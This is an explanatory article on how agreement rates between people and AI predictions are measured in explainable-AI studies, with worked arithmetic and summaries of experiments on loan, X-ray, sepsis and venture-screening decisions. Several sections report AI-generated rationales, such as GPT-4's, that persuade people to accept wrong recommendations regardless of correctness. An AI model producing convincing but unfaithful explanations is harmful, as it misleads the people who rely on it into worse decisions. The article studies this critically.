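# Agreement rates as a measure of the quality of AI explanations, and how to read comparisons between groups

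## What does an agreement rate measure in a study of model explanations?

In research on explainable artificial intelligence, the agreement rate (or agreement fraction) is the share of decisions in which a person's final answer matches an AI model's prediction. Researchers report it in experiments where people use a model's help to decide, for example, whether a skin lesion is malignant or a hotel review is genuine. In many of these experiments, researchers accompany the prediction with a model explanation, meaning information about why the model made it, to test whether the explanation changes what people do.

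In one trial from *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022), a participant sees the profile of a 25-year-old with a master's degree. The participant also sees a model's prediction that this person earns more than $50,000 a year, with "Education" highlighted as the feature behind the prediction. The participant then answers "above" or "below" $50,000. "Above" counts as agreement with the model and "below" as disagreement, whatever the person actually earns.

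Most people come to such a trial with beliefs about the task, for instance that education raises income. These beliefs are the participant's intuition, and the explanation in this trial fits them. Researchers can also build trials in which the explanation does not fit intuition, for example by highlighting "Age" as the reason a 25-year-old should earn a lot. An instance category is a set of cases that share a property of this kind, such as an explanation that fits intuition. An experimental group is the set of participants who see the same version of the study. Chen and colleagues, for example, showed one group the real feature names and another only "feature A" and "feature B".

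### Three quantities with one name

"Agreement" can also mean a participant's rating of how far they agree with a model's answer. Pias, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The Drawback of Insight*, showed about 225 people blurred photographs of objects, each with a label from a simulated classifier, and asked them to rate their agreement with the label on a seven-point scale. Some participants saw only the label ("This is a trophy"). Others also saw an empty explanation (it looks like a trophy) or a real one (it has a gold-coloured cup and a white base). People who were less at ease with technology gave higher agreement ratings when there was no explanation. But a move from 5 to 6 on this scale need not mean a different decision, and participants never had to name the object themselves.

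A third kind of agreement rate measures how closely the model's explanation matches the reasons that people give. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) describes a question-answering task in which a model must also pick out the sentences that support its answer. One question asks for the area of the desert around the town of Ghanzi. Human annotators had marked two sentences as support, one placing Ghanzi in the Kalahari and one giving the desert's area. A model answered correctly, but it selected only one of these sentences, plus an irrelevant one about Ghanzi's size. Half of the sentences it selected were correct, and it found half of the correct sentences, so its F1 score (the harmonic mean of those two shares) was 0.5. Scores of this type don't involve any decisions by study participants, and Schuff and colleagues found that they correlate poorly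 with people's own ratings of the explanations.

Two parties can agree on an answer without sharing the reasons for it, or share reasons and reach different answers. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children, along with replies from three AI advisors. One advisor recommended the decision that the participant's measured values favoured, one argued from those values but recommended the opposite decision, and one both argued from those values and recommended the decision they favoured. Participants most often said they would consult the advisor that argued from their values but recommended the opposite decision (40% of selections). A count of matching answers would include that advisor only as a disagreement.

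From here on, we focus mainly on matching final answers. Of the three, they record behaviour most directly, and researchers usually use "reliance" to mean behaviour. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines over-reliance as something a person does, as distinct from trust, which is an attitude.

### The formula and its averages

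He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, give the standard formula:

agreement rate = number of final decisions that match the model's prediction ÷ total number of decisions

The correct answer appears nowhere in this formula. Neither does the explanation, nor the answer that the participant would have given alone.

In this invented example, three participants in one experimental group each judge four cases. The explanation fits their intuition in cases 1 and 2 and conflicts with it in cases 3 and 4. A 1 means the participant's final answer matches the prediction, and a 0 means it does not.

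| Participant | Case 1 (fits) | Case 2 (fits) | Case 3 (conflicts) | Case 4 (conflicts) | Participant's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Chloe | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Rate for the case | 100% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 50% |

Averaging along a row gives a participant's rate. Averaging over both cases in a category gives the category's rate. That rate is 5 out of 6 (83%) where the explanation fits and 1 out of 6 (17%) where it conflicts. The group's rate is 6 out of 12, or 50%. If each participant sees only one case per category, as in Chen and colleagues' study, the category's rate is the share of participants who agreed on that case.

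In a complete table like this one, averaging the participants' rates, averaging the category rates and pooling all the decisions give the same group rate. The results can differ once the table has gaps. If Chloe leaves after case 1, her rate becomes 100%, and the mean of the three participants' rates is 75%. Pooling the nine remaining decisions gives 67%, and the mean of the two category rates (now 100% and 25%) is 62.5%. All three are legitimate averages, so a paper should state which one it reports. For comparisons between groups, it is better to compute each participant's rate first, as Chen and colleagues did, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other and a statistical test that treats them as independent will overstate the evidence.

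The group's rate also depends on the category mix, the share of cases in each category. In the complete table, the rate is half of 83% plus half of 17%, or 50%. If the researcher had used three fitting cases for every conflicting one, and participants had responded to each kind as they did before, the rate would have been 67%.

### Advice after a first answer, or at once

A participant can agree with the model in two ways. Someone who thinks a master's degree usually means a good income would have answered "above" in the opening trial without seeing the model's prediction. This kind of agreement is called overlap. Someone else would have answered "below" because 25 is young, but switches to "above" after seeing the prediction. Both give the same final answer, but only the second person relied on the model.

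Whether a researcher can separate the two depends on when the advice appears. In Chen and colleagues' one-step design, participants saw the profile, prediction and explanation together and answered once. In He and colleagues' two-step design, participants first solved a logic problem alone, then saw the AI's advice on it and could change their choice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) follows the same order and also records people's confidence before and after the advice.

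With first answers in hand, the agreement rate splits into parts. Let d be the share of first answers that differ from the model's prediction, and s the share of those that the participant then changes to match it (the switch fraction). If nobody abandons an answer that they already share with the model, then

agreement rate = (1 − d) + d × s

where 1 − d is overlap and d × s is reliance. Imagine a study in which 80% of first answers already match the model and nobody changes the rest. In another study, 60% match at first, and participants adopt the model's answer in half of the remaining cases. Both end with an agreement rate of 80%, although the model had no influence on the answers in one and changed a fifth of them in the other. In a one-step design the researcher sees only the 80%.

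Overlap can easily make up most of an agreement rate. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 10 datasets from fields such as medical diagnosis and deepfake detection, and found that people's own judgments differed from the AI's in about 33% of cases. When they differed, people adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time if it was right and about 20% of the time if it was wrong. These averages imply an agreement rate of roughly 77%, with about 67 points from overlap and 10 from reliance. The split is approximate because it comes from multiplying averages taken over very different tasks.

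For four of the 10 datasets, Berger and colleagues had no first answers from the people who received advice, so they estimated reliance from a control group that worked without any. If 60% of the control group and 80% of the advised group match the AI on a case, agreement has risen by 20 points out of a possible 40, which gives an acceptance rate of 50%. This method is a reasonable fallback, but it recovers overlap only as an average, and only if the two groups are alike. It also misses movement in opposite directions, because agreement would rise by the same 20 points if 25 people in 100 moved towards the AI and 5 moved away. To identify overlap in an individual decision, a researcher needs that person's own first answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that the person has a prediction of their own, on the grounds that reliance is hard to conceive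 of without one.

The two-step protocol is now common in at least one part of the field. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments, of which 20 used a two-step (sequential) protocol and 4 used a concurrent one, with some using both. Eight reported an agreement fraction. But the review excluded studies that measured only agreement, accuracy or switching, and those studies presumably had the least need to collect a first answer. The figure of 20 out of 22 therefore probably overstates how often researchers who report agreement could separate out the overlap.

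Asking people for a first answer changes the behaviour under study. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-ray images of dogs. Some saw the AI's output together with the image, and others saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis. Those who made a provisional diagnosis agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right, and rarely revised their answers. The sample was small, and Fogliato and colleagues note that an earlier experiment with a similar setup detected no such difference. The one-step design, which shows the AI's output from the start, has the opposite problem. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) lists several studies in which explanations anchored people who saw them before forming a view. An agreement rate from one protocol is therefore a poor benchmark for a rate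 from the other.

The X-ray study also shows how much agreement a task's design can produce. A panel of experts judged only about 7% of the findings to be present, and every answer on the form defaulted to "no". A radiologist who left the form unchanged would have matched the panel about 93% of the time and had a high agreement rate with any reasonably accurate model.

### What agreement could show about an explanation's quality

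People who call an explanation good may mean that it is faithful, plausible or useful. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing people find it. Usefulness, in this setting, is whether people make better decisions with the explanation than without it.

Schuff and colleagues use a thought experiment to separate faithfulness from plausibility. Suppose an explanation describes system A correctly and convinces its readers. If A is replaced with a system B that works differently, and the explanation stays the same, it is just as plausible but no longer faithful. The same argument applies to agreement. If B makes the same predictions as A, participants see the same screens and have no reason to answer differently, so the agreement rate cannot be evidence of faithfulness. In an extreme case, Chen and colleagues were able to measure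 agreement without a working model for the explanations to be faithful to, because they constructed the predictions and the highlighted features themselves.

An agreement rate is more likely to measure plausibility, or how convincing people find an explanation. If two groups see the same cases with the same predictions, and only the explanations differ, a higher agreement rate in one group suggests that its explanation was more convincing. This assumes that people accept a prediction more readily when they find the reasons for it convincing, and that nothing else about the explanation affects agreement. The second assumption may be false, because some participants might defer to a system just because it offers reasons, without reading them.

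An explanation can be faithful, or seem helpful, without being useful. Chen and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation helps people see where a model is wrong only if they have some relevant intuition to compare it with. Schuff and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants rated one of two decision aids as more helpful but performed significantly better with the other.

Agreement can be a proxy for usefulness only if the model is right in the cases where the explanation changes people's answers. The agreement rate equals participants' accuracy when the model is always right, but the two can differ when it makes mistakes, and the agreement rate alone doesn't show by how much. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment that varied how much detail and explanation came with an AI's advice. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, an agreement rate of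 69.5%. About two thirds of those overrides (20.8 of the 30.5 percentage points) were mistakes, but calculating that share requires knowing which advice was correct.

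## Why can people agree more without deciding better?

An explanation can raise agreement by leading people to accept more right predictions, which improves their decisions, or more wrong ones, which makes their decisions worse. Many explanations do both, so the overall effect on decisions depends on the balance between the two.

### The arithmetic of right and wrong predictions

Let a be the model's accuracy, meaning the share of cases in which its prediction is right. Let c be the share of right predictions that people accept, and w the share of wrong predictions that they accept. ("Accepting" a prediction here just means giving the same final answer, so it includes overlap.) Then

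agreement rate = a × c + (1 − a) × w

In a task with only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong prediction gives the right answer. The accuracy of people's final decisions is therefore

final accuracy = a × c + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

The first term is the same in both formulas. The second differs, because a higher w raises agreement and lowers accuracy.

Suppose a model labels 100 hotel reviews as genuine or fake and gets 70 of them right. Three groups of readers see the labels and then make their own decisions:

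| Group | Right labels accepted (of 70) | Wrong labels accepted (of 30) | Agreement rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 15 | 70% | 70% |
| B | 65 | 5 | 70% | 90% |
| C | 68 | 20 | 88% | 78% |

Groups A and B agree with the model equally often, but A makes 30 mistakes and B makes 10. Group C agrees with the model far more often than B does but is less accurate, because it accepts 15 more of the model's wrong labels and only 3 more of its right ones.

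Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, pointed out that an agreement rate only confines accuracy to a range. The limits of that range take a few lines to derive. Write r for the agreement rate, and x for the share of all cases in which the model is right and the person accepts. The wrong predictions that people accept then make up r − x of all cases, and the wrong predictions that they reject make up (1 − a) − (r − x). Final accuracy is the sum of x and those correct rejections:

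final accuracy = x + (1 − a) − (r − x) = 1 − a − r + 2x

With a and r fixed, only x can vary. It is largest when people accept right predictions before any wrong ones, which makes x equal to a or r, whichever is smaller. It is smallest when they accept every wrong prediction first, which makes x equal to a + r − 1, or zero if that is negative. Substituting these two values gives

|a + r − 1| ≤ final accuracy ≤ 1 − |a − r|

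For the hotel reviews, if people agree with the model 70% of the time, their accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. Readers who accepted 70% of the labels at random would get about 58% of the reviews right. The range is narrower when agreement is very high, since someone who always agrees is as accurate as the model. If the model is right in two thirds of cases and people agree 90% of the time, their accuracy must be between 56.7% and 76.7%. (The paper misprints this example as 43.3% to 77.7%.) The width of the range is twice the smallest of a, 1 − a, r and 1 − r. If the model's accuracy and the agreement rate are both between 60% and 90%, as is common, the range is 20 to 80 percentage points wide.

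These limits apply to tasks with two possible answers. When there are more, a person can reject a wrong prediction and still choose a wrong answer, so the lower limit becomes a + r − 1, or zero if that is negative. The upper limit stays the same as long as each case has a single right answer.

An increase in agreement can improve decisions even when it is the same for right and wrong predictions. Suppose a model is 70% accurate and an explanation makes readers 10 percentage points more likely to accept any prediction. Per 100 reviews, they would accept 7 more right predictions and 3 more wrong ones, so their accuracy would rise by 4 points. To cancel out the benefit, acceptance of wrong predictions has to rise a ÷ (1 − a) times as much as acceptance of right ones, where a is the model's accuracy. This ratio is 2.3 for a model with 70% accuracy and 9 for one with 90%. Agreement is therefore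 a better guide to decision quality when the model is very accurate, and a poor one when it makes many mistakes. Researchers often include many mistakes on purpose to see how people respond to them.

Something close to this cancellation happened in a pilot experiment by Jakubik and colleagues. They asked 121 people to decide on 12 loan applications each, with advice from an AI that was right on 8 and wrong on 4. One group saw only the advice. A second also saw predicted outcomes, meaning how much money they could expect to gain or lose with each option. A third saw how much weight the model gave to each feature. Predicted outcomes raised acceptance of wrong advice from 62% to 71%, and acceptance of right advice from about 80% to 84%. Overall agreement therefore rose from about 74% to 80%, while accuracy went from 65.9% to 65.5%. When an AI is right two thirds of the time, accuracy stays the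 same if acceptance of wrong advice rises twice as much as acceptance of right advice, and here it rose slightly more than that. A reader who saw only the agreement rates would probably conclude that predicted outcomes were the better form of advice. The sample was small and the rise in acceptance of wrong advice was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), so the experiment illustrates the arithmetic but is weak evidence for an effect of predicted outcomes.

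### Four other reasons to agree

Ideally, an explanation helps people accept right predictions and reject wrong ones. But people also agree with a model because they already had the same answer, because the explanation is persuasive whether or not the prediction is right, because they know too little to object, or because the explanation fits what they already believe.

The first of these, overlap, depends heavily on the number of possible answers. MIT Solve, which runs yearly competitions for social ventures, has to decide which entries deserve a full review. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 72 experts and 156 community screeners pass or fail 48 entries to a global health competition. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: no AI, a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4 (the "black-box" condition),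 or the same kind of recommendation with a written rationale (the "narrative" condition).

According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the study by the technology company Okoone, screeners who never saw GPT-4's recommendations matched its decisions 54% of the time. In each of the AI conditions, agreement was about 75%, so about 54 of those 75 points could be agreement that would have happened without AI. By the control-group method from the previous section, agreement rose by about 21 points out of a possible 46, which suggests that screeners adopted the recommendation in a little under half of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed.

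Overlap was much lower in a study of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, asked critical-care physicians to choose among 14 to 16 treatment plans for each patient. Without advice, only 8% of their choices matched what the AI would have recommended. Choosing at random would give about 50% agreement in a pass-or-fail task and about 7% in a task with 15 options, so the agreement rates from these two studies are not comparable. Overlap also doesn't imply that anyone is right, since a person and a model can both mistake a well-written fake review for a genuine one.

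Overlap affects the level of agreement more than it affects the difference between groups. If a researcher randomly assigns people to groups and shows them all the same cases, the groups should have about the same overlap, and any difference in overlap will be due to chance.

#### Persuasion by a convincing text

A well-written explanation can persuade people to accept a prediction whether or not it is right, and language models are good at writing such explanations. GPT-4 produces its rationales the same way it produces its recommendations, by generating likely words. Lane and colleagues therefore treat the rationales as plausible stories and do not assume that they describe how the model reached its answer.

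The effect of the rationales depended on the grounds for the recommendation. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on objective grounds, which screeners could check against the application, adding a rationale made no significant difference to how often they followed the recommendation. When the grounds were subjective, they followed recommendations with a rationale 12 percentage points more often than those without one. The researchers also tracked mouse clicks and found that screeners who engaged more with an objective recommendation to fail an entry were more likely to overrule it, especially if it came with a rationale. This suggests that a rationale can help people find errors when it makes claims they can verify.

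The extra compliance did not lead to better decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a conference version of the study, covers 3,002 screening decisions. Screeners in both AI conditions outperformed those without AI, but those given rationales did no better than those given only recommendations. Screeners were more likely to go along with a rationale when it was more persuasive and more consistent across the judging criteria.

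The results in the 2026 version are less favourable to rationales. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that bare recommendations improved decision quality and recommendations with rationales did not. Screeners who saw rationales were particularly likely to follow GPT-4 when it recommended rejection, and they rejected more entries that an expert panel thought should advance. They also made fewer "productive overrides", in which a screener correctly overrules a mistaken recommendation. The two versions differ on whether screeners with rationales did better than screeners without AI, but in neither did rationales improve on the recommendation alone. The benchmark is the judgement of four experts, who could be wrong about which ventures will succeed. Overall agreement was about 75% with or without a rationale, so that average alone gives little reason to suspect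 a difference in decision quality.

Doctors can be persuaded in the same way. In *Fool Me Once*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students each examine 80 chest X-rays. For each image, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was not present, maybe present or definitely present. The researchers selected the images so that the AI was right 70% of the time. Every participant saw 20 images in each of four conditions: no explanation, a saliency map (a heat map of the areas that most influenced the model), a written explanation, or both. Three radiologists had already judged whether each suggestion was right and rated how much correct information each explanation contained.

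Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when it gave a written explanation, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other explanation types. Across all images, accuracy did not differ significantly between conditions. But when the AI was wrong, participants with written explanations were 6.2 points less accurate than those with saliency maps and 7.3 points less than those with both.

Suppose that accuracy was the same, agreement was 3.5 points higher, and the AI was right 70% of the time. The formulas then give acceptance rates that are 2.5 points higher for right suggestions and 5.8 points higher for wrong ones, which is close to the differences that the researchers measured. A small increase in average agreement can thus come with a fairly large increase in mistakes on the cases where the AI is wrong.

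Wrong suggestions were most persuasive when the explanation contained a lot of correct information. In those cases, participants with a written explanation were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than participants with none. An explanation can accurately describe a shadow on the lung and still attribute it to the wrong disease. A doctor who checks the description against the image will find it accurate and may take this as support for the diagnosis.

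Participants also liked the written explanations best and thought the AI with saliency maps was less accurate, although the same classifier produced all the suggestions. Some of the differences that Kayser and colleagues found were no longer significant after they corrected for the number of tests, so the individual figures are less reliable than the general pattern.

Numbers, like text, can persuade people. In the lending pilot, most of the extra agreement came from cases where the AI advised against a loan and showed a predicted loss. Participants followed 80.6% of those recommendations, compared with 70.7% among those who saw no explanation (p = 0.08 for the difference across the three groups). Jakubik and colleagues had expected this, because people tend to give more weight to losses than to equal gains. A predicted loss has this effect even if the prediction is wrong.

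#### Deference by people who know little

People who cannot judge a case themselves may accept an answer simply because a model offers one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, with five experiments and 3,132 participants. They chose difficult questions that the AI would answer wrongly, and participants could always decline to answer. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* reports that the questions were about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. It also reports that participants in the first experiment declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%.

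Across the experiments, people working alone answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for people with access to AI, but the people with AI were almost twice as confident. When the researchers paid for correct answers and charged for wrong ones, participants with AI followed it less, but they still declined to answer much less often than people without it.

The experiments compared access to AI with no access, so they don't isolate the effect of an explanation. They do show that people who would otherwise have said "I don't know" readily adopt a model's answer. An ordinary agreement study doesn't offer that option, so these people would have to guess or defer to the model, and both can count as agreement.

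An explanation can encourage people to defer to an AI even if they don't read it closely, because its mere presence may make the system look competent. Jakubik and colleagues cite an experiment in which people followed an AI's advice more often when it came with explanations, even if the content of those explanations was random. Experiments like this help distinguish deference from persuasion. If the content is what persuades people, replacing it with irrelevant material should remove the effect, so if agreement stays high, they are probably responding to the presence of an explanation.

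Experts can defer too. In the MIT Solve experiment, they responded to the recommendations and rationales in much the same way as the community screeners. One possible reason is that knowledge of a field helps less with subjective criteria, where there is no fact to check.

#### A match with prior belief

An explanation may also raise agreement because it repeats what a person already believes. This differs from overlap, which concerns only the answer. Suppose a loan officer believes that people with high credit scores repay their debts, but hasn't decided about an applicant. The model recommends approval and highlights the applicant's high credit score. This fits her belief, so she approves the loan without looking closely at its size. If the loan is too large for the applicant's income, the explanation has drawn her attention away from the problem.

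Such a belief can also help. If the model had recommended approval because of the applicant's postcode, the officer might have found the reason strange and looked for a mistake. Whether an explanation that matches a person's belief improves their decisions depends on whether the belief is accurate for the cases in the study.

Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) note in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions* that developers increasingly match explanations to users' own criteria to make them easier to use and trust. They warn that this can steer people's decisions, especially if the explanation is inaccurate but plausible, and add that there is little quantitative evidence on how the degree of alignment matters across tasks. Chen and colleagues' income-prediction study varies the match directly. The next section covers that study and their theorem on explanations and intuition.

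### What a fall in agreement can mean

Less agreement can also mean better decisions. For example, in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 90 people to rate the accuracy of ten chatbot claims on a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). The claims were about website visits, such as the percentage of South African mobile users who put an item in their shopping cart. Six claims were correct, and the researchers had introduced errors into the other four. In one of these, the chatbot rounded a ratio of 1,844 up and claimed that it was over 2,000.

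A third of the participants saw only the claims, a third also saw the computer code behind them, and a third saw "citations", which listed the steps of the analysis and their results. The mean ratings were as follows, with the average over all ten claims calculated from the other two columns:

| Explanation | Six correct claims | Four wrong claims | All ten claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.63 | 1.32 |
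| Code | 2.40 | 0.03 | 1.45 |
| Citations | 2.79 | −2.17 | 0.81 |

People with citations were the best at telling correct claims from wrong ones, while people without explanations rated the wrong claims higher than the correct ones. But averaged over all ten claims, ratings were lowest with citations. A researcher who reported only that average, as a measure of agreement with the chatbot, would rank the three conditions almost in reverse order of how well people judged the claims. Participants with citations also gave the chatbot the lowest ratings for overall reliability, probably because they had noticed its errors.

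The ranking also depends on how many claims are wrong. If only one claim in ten had been wrong, and people had rated correct and wrong claims as they did here, the averages would have been 2.29 for citations, 2.16 for code and 1.16 for no explanation. Citations would then have come first, even though only the chatbot's accuracy had changed. Citations rank above code on average only if fewer than about 15% of the claims are wrong.

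In an earlier experiment with 90 other people, Law and colleagues used only correct claims. Ratings were 2.55 with citations, 2.44 with code and 0.93 with no explanation, and the difference between citations and code was not significant. That experiment alone could not show that citations were much better at exposing errors, or even that either explanation did more than make the chatbot sound convincing.

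In the experiment with wrong claims, the citation group had an advantage because the system marked those claims in red and highlighted the inconsistency, so participants didn't have to find the errors themselves. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the effect came from the listed steps and how much from the warning. The code group had no such warning and still rated wrong claims 1.6 points lower than the group without explanations, so the warning is unlikely to be the only reason that explanations helped. Participants also only rated the claims and made no decisions based on them.

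The sepsis study does involve decisions, and it shows that people can benefit from advice they don't accept. Sivaraman and colleagues gave 228 US physicians four to six difficult cases each, based on real patients. Some physicians saw a single recommended plan for fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Five specialists had already rated every plan. When the recommendation was on screen, physicians chose exactly that plan only 26.8% of the time, which looks like a failure.

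But the advice on these cases was mostly poor. If the physicians had always followed it, 31.8% of their decisions would have been optimal, whereas 56.3% actually were. Unaided physicians made optimal decisions 47.1% of the time, although the difference from 56.3% could be due to chance (p = 0.077).

Many physicians who saw a recommendation seem to have adapted it, keeping one part of the plan, often the fluids, and moving one step away on the other. When the advice was poor, they chose such an adjacent plan 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% for unaided physicians (p = 0.09). In those cases, adjacent plans were optimal far more often than plans further away. When the advice was good, they chose adjacent plans 21.3% of the time, compared with 48.7% for unaided physicians. An agreement rate counts an adapted plan as a disagreement, just like a plan that has nothing in common with the advice.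 However, the physicians did not consistently judge the recommendation well, since their shift towards the exact plan was not significantly larger for good advice than for poor advice.

Another group of physicians saw two or three "options to consider". They chose one of the listed plans 38.5% of the time, compared with 26.8% in the group with a single recommendation, but only 47.9% of their decisions were optimal. The agreement rates can't be compared fairly, because a longer list is easier to match by chance, and the difference in decision quality was not significant (p = 0.14). Still, the data don't support the idea that the format with more agreement was better. The study varied the format of the advice, not the explanation, but agreement would also be a poor measure of any explanation that helps people improve on a model's answer.

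A fall in agreement can also be harmful. If a model is right but gives a poor explanation, people may reject a prediction that they would have accepted without an explanation. This happened in the X-ray study when the AI correctly identified aspiration (food or liquid in the lungs). The radiologists gave its explanations low ratings, and participants who saw them were less willing to agree with the AI and less accurate than those who saw no explanation. In another case, the AI wrongly suggested atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung), and the fall in agreement was an improvement because poor explanations helped participants notice the error.

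Kayser and colleagues found that explanations helped when a good explanation accompanied a correct suggestion or a poor one accompanied a wrong suggestion. In these cases, participants who saw both a written explanation and a saliency map were 6.3 points more accurate than those who saw no explanation. When the explanation's quality did not match the suggestion's correctness, accuracy with saliency maps fell by 4.9 points.

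The quality of written explanations mattered less, because people tended to go along with them anyway. This helped when the AI was right but its explanation was poor. In those cases, participants with written explanations were 6.6 points more accurate than those with saliency maps, and 5.7 points more accurate than those with both. But the same readiness to agree led to more mistakes when the AI was wrong. A study in which the model is nearly always right will therefore favour explanations that people accept uncritically, and a study with many model errors will penalise them.

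### When agreement is the right outcome

Agreement is the right measure for some questions, such as whether an explanation changes uptake, meaning how often people act on a model's advice. Suppose a hospital has good evidence that a model detects a disease better than its doctors do, but the doctors keep ignoring it. Agreement rates would directly show which explanation gets the doctors to use the model. Someone who suspects, like Yang and colleagues, that tailored explanations can manipulate people also needs to measure agreement, to find out how far those explanations move people's decisions.

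Organisations may also care about uptake because it saves time. In 2025 MIT Solve received more than 2,900 applications, which would have taken over 190 hours to screen by hand. According to MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* (2026), an AI tool halved screening time without loss of quality. Such savings would presumably disappear if screeners checked a tool's recommendations in full and then overruled most of them.

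A more ambitious defence is that deference can be sensible. Someone with no ability to recognise fake hotel reviews will get about 50 out of 100 right by guessing. With a model that is right 70% of the time, they will get 70 right if they always agree with it, but only 62 if they agree 80% of the time and choose at random which labels to reject. Each additional percentage point of agreement adds 0.4 points to this person's accuracy, so even an explanation with no information would help if it led them to stop overruling the model. There is some evidence of this benefit in practice. MIT Solve found that AI assistance helped novice reviewers the most and narrowed the gap between them and more experienced ones.

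This argument requires the model to be more reliable than the person on the cases where they disagree. In a two-answer task, one of them must be right whenever they disagree, so switching to the model's answer improves accuracy only if the model is right in more than half of those cases. High overall accuracy doesn't guarantee this. A model could be right 90% of the time and still be wrong in most of the cases where an expert disagrees with it, if the expert disagrees only when the model's answer looks clearly wrong.

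A model can also have a good overall record and perform badly on the cases where people most want advice. Before running their experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues tested the sepsis model on the records of 6,928 patients. They estimated that, overall, following its recommendations would have led to better outcomes than the clinicians' decisions did. But its advantage was significantly smaller for patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, and for patients whose plausible treatments varied widely. In both groups, the point estimates were better for the clinicians' decisions. A physician who knew only the overall result would have had reason to defer. On the complex cases in the experiment, a physician who always deferred would have made the optimal decision 31.8% of the time, compared with 47.1% for unaided physicians.

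Researchers who use agreement as a stand-in for good decisions, because they think people ought to defer to the model, therefore need to know at least how often the model is right on the study's cases and how often people are right without it. Knowing how often the model is right when the two disagree would be even more useful, but that requires people's answers from before they saw the model's. Several of the reliance measures in a later section start from those first answers.

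## What did the income-prediction experiment test, and what can its averages show?

In 2023, Chen and colleagues published the final version of their income-prediction experiment in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, together with a theory about when explanations can help people make decisions. The theory implies a best strategy for people who know nothing about a task, and that strategy is hard to reconcile with the name they gave their main finding, "over-reliance".

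### The truth, the prediction and the error

For any case, the theory distinguishes the true answer (Y), the model's prediction (Ŷ) and the model's error (Z), which is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. Chen and colleagues define human understanding as the match between a person's beliefs about these three and the facts. They reviewed 32 experiments on explanations, and every quantitative measure of behaviour they knew of related to at least one of the three.

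Participants see the model's prediction, so they only have to judge what the correct answer is and whether the model is wrong. When a task has two possible answers, either judgment determines the other. A participant who answers "below" when the model predicts "above" therefore seems to think that the model has made an error. This is why Chen and colleagues use agreement to measure what people believe about the model's error.

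The theory also separates two kinds of task. In "emulation" tasks, such as recognising objects in photographs, people already know the answer and the model learns to imitate them. They can see at once whether a prediction is wrong, so an explanation can't improve their decision. In "discovery" tasks, such as detecting fake reviews or predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, people don't know the answer, and an explanation might help.

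Even if people do better in a discovery task, it is often unclear why. A participant might notice something odd in the explanation, conclude that the model is wrong, and choose the other answer. Or she might decide on her own answer first and infer that the model is wrong because it disagrees with her. Both count as disagreement, but the explanation plays a part only in the first. Chen and colleagues point out that experimental data can't distinguish these two sequences without further assumptions.

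### Why an explanation adds nothing without intuitions

The central result, Theorem 2, is that once people can see a prediction, an explanation derived only from the model can't further improve their understanding of the truth or the model's error unless they bring intuitions about the task.

The proof for discovery tasks has three steps. First, an explanation is computed from the model and the case, without the true answer, so it adds no information about the true answer to someone who already has both. Second, Chen and colleagues assume that the prediction is the best answer the model can give, which means the model has already used any information in the explanation that could directly improve the prediction. Third, a person with no intuitions can't judge the case for herself, so the best she can do is follow the prediction, with or without an explanation.

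In a discovery task, therefore, a person and a model together can outperform both the person alone and the model alone only if the person has some useful intuition. Researchers call outperforming both "complementary performance", a common goal of work on explanations.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an alien who sorts texts by topic but understands no human language. A model labels a text "sports" and highlights the word "basketball". The alien can learn that the model associates this string of characters with the sports category. But the alien doesn't know what basketball is, so it can't tell whether the label is correct.

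The second step of the proof is only about the best single answer, which limits where the theorem applies. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time when it reports high confidence and 60% of the time when it reports low confidence. Someone with no intuitions should follow it in both situations, so the confidence score doesn't improve her answers. But the score does show when an error is more likely, which would be useful if she could pass difficult cases to a colleague. The theorem therefore fits experiments like the income study, where participants have to choose one of two answers, better than it fits workplaces where people can ask for help.

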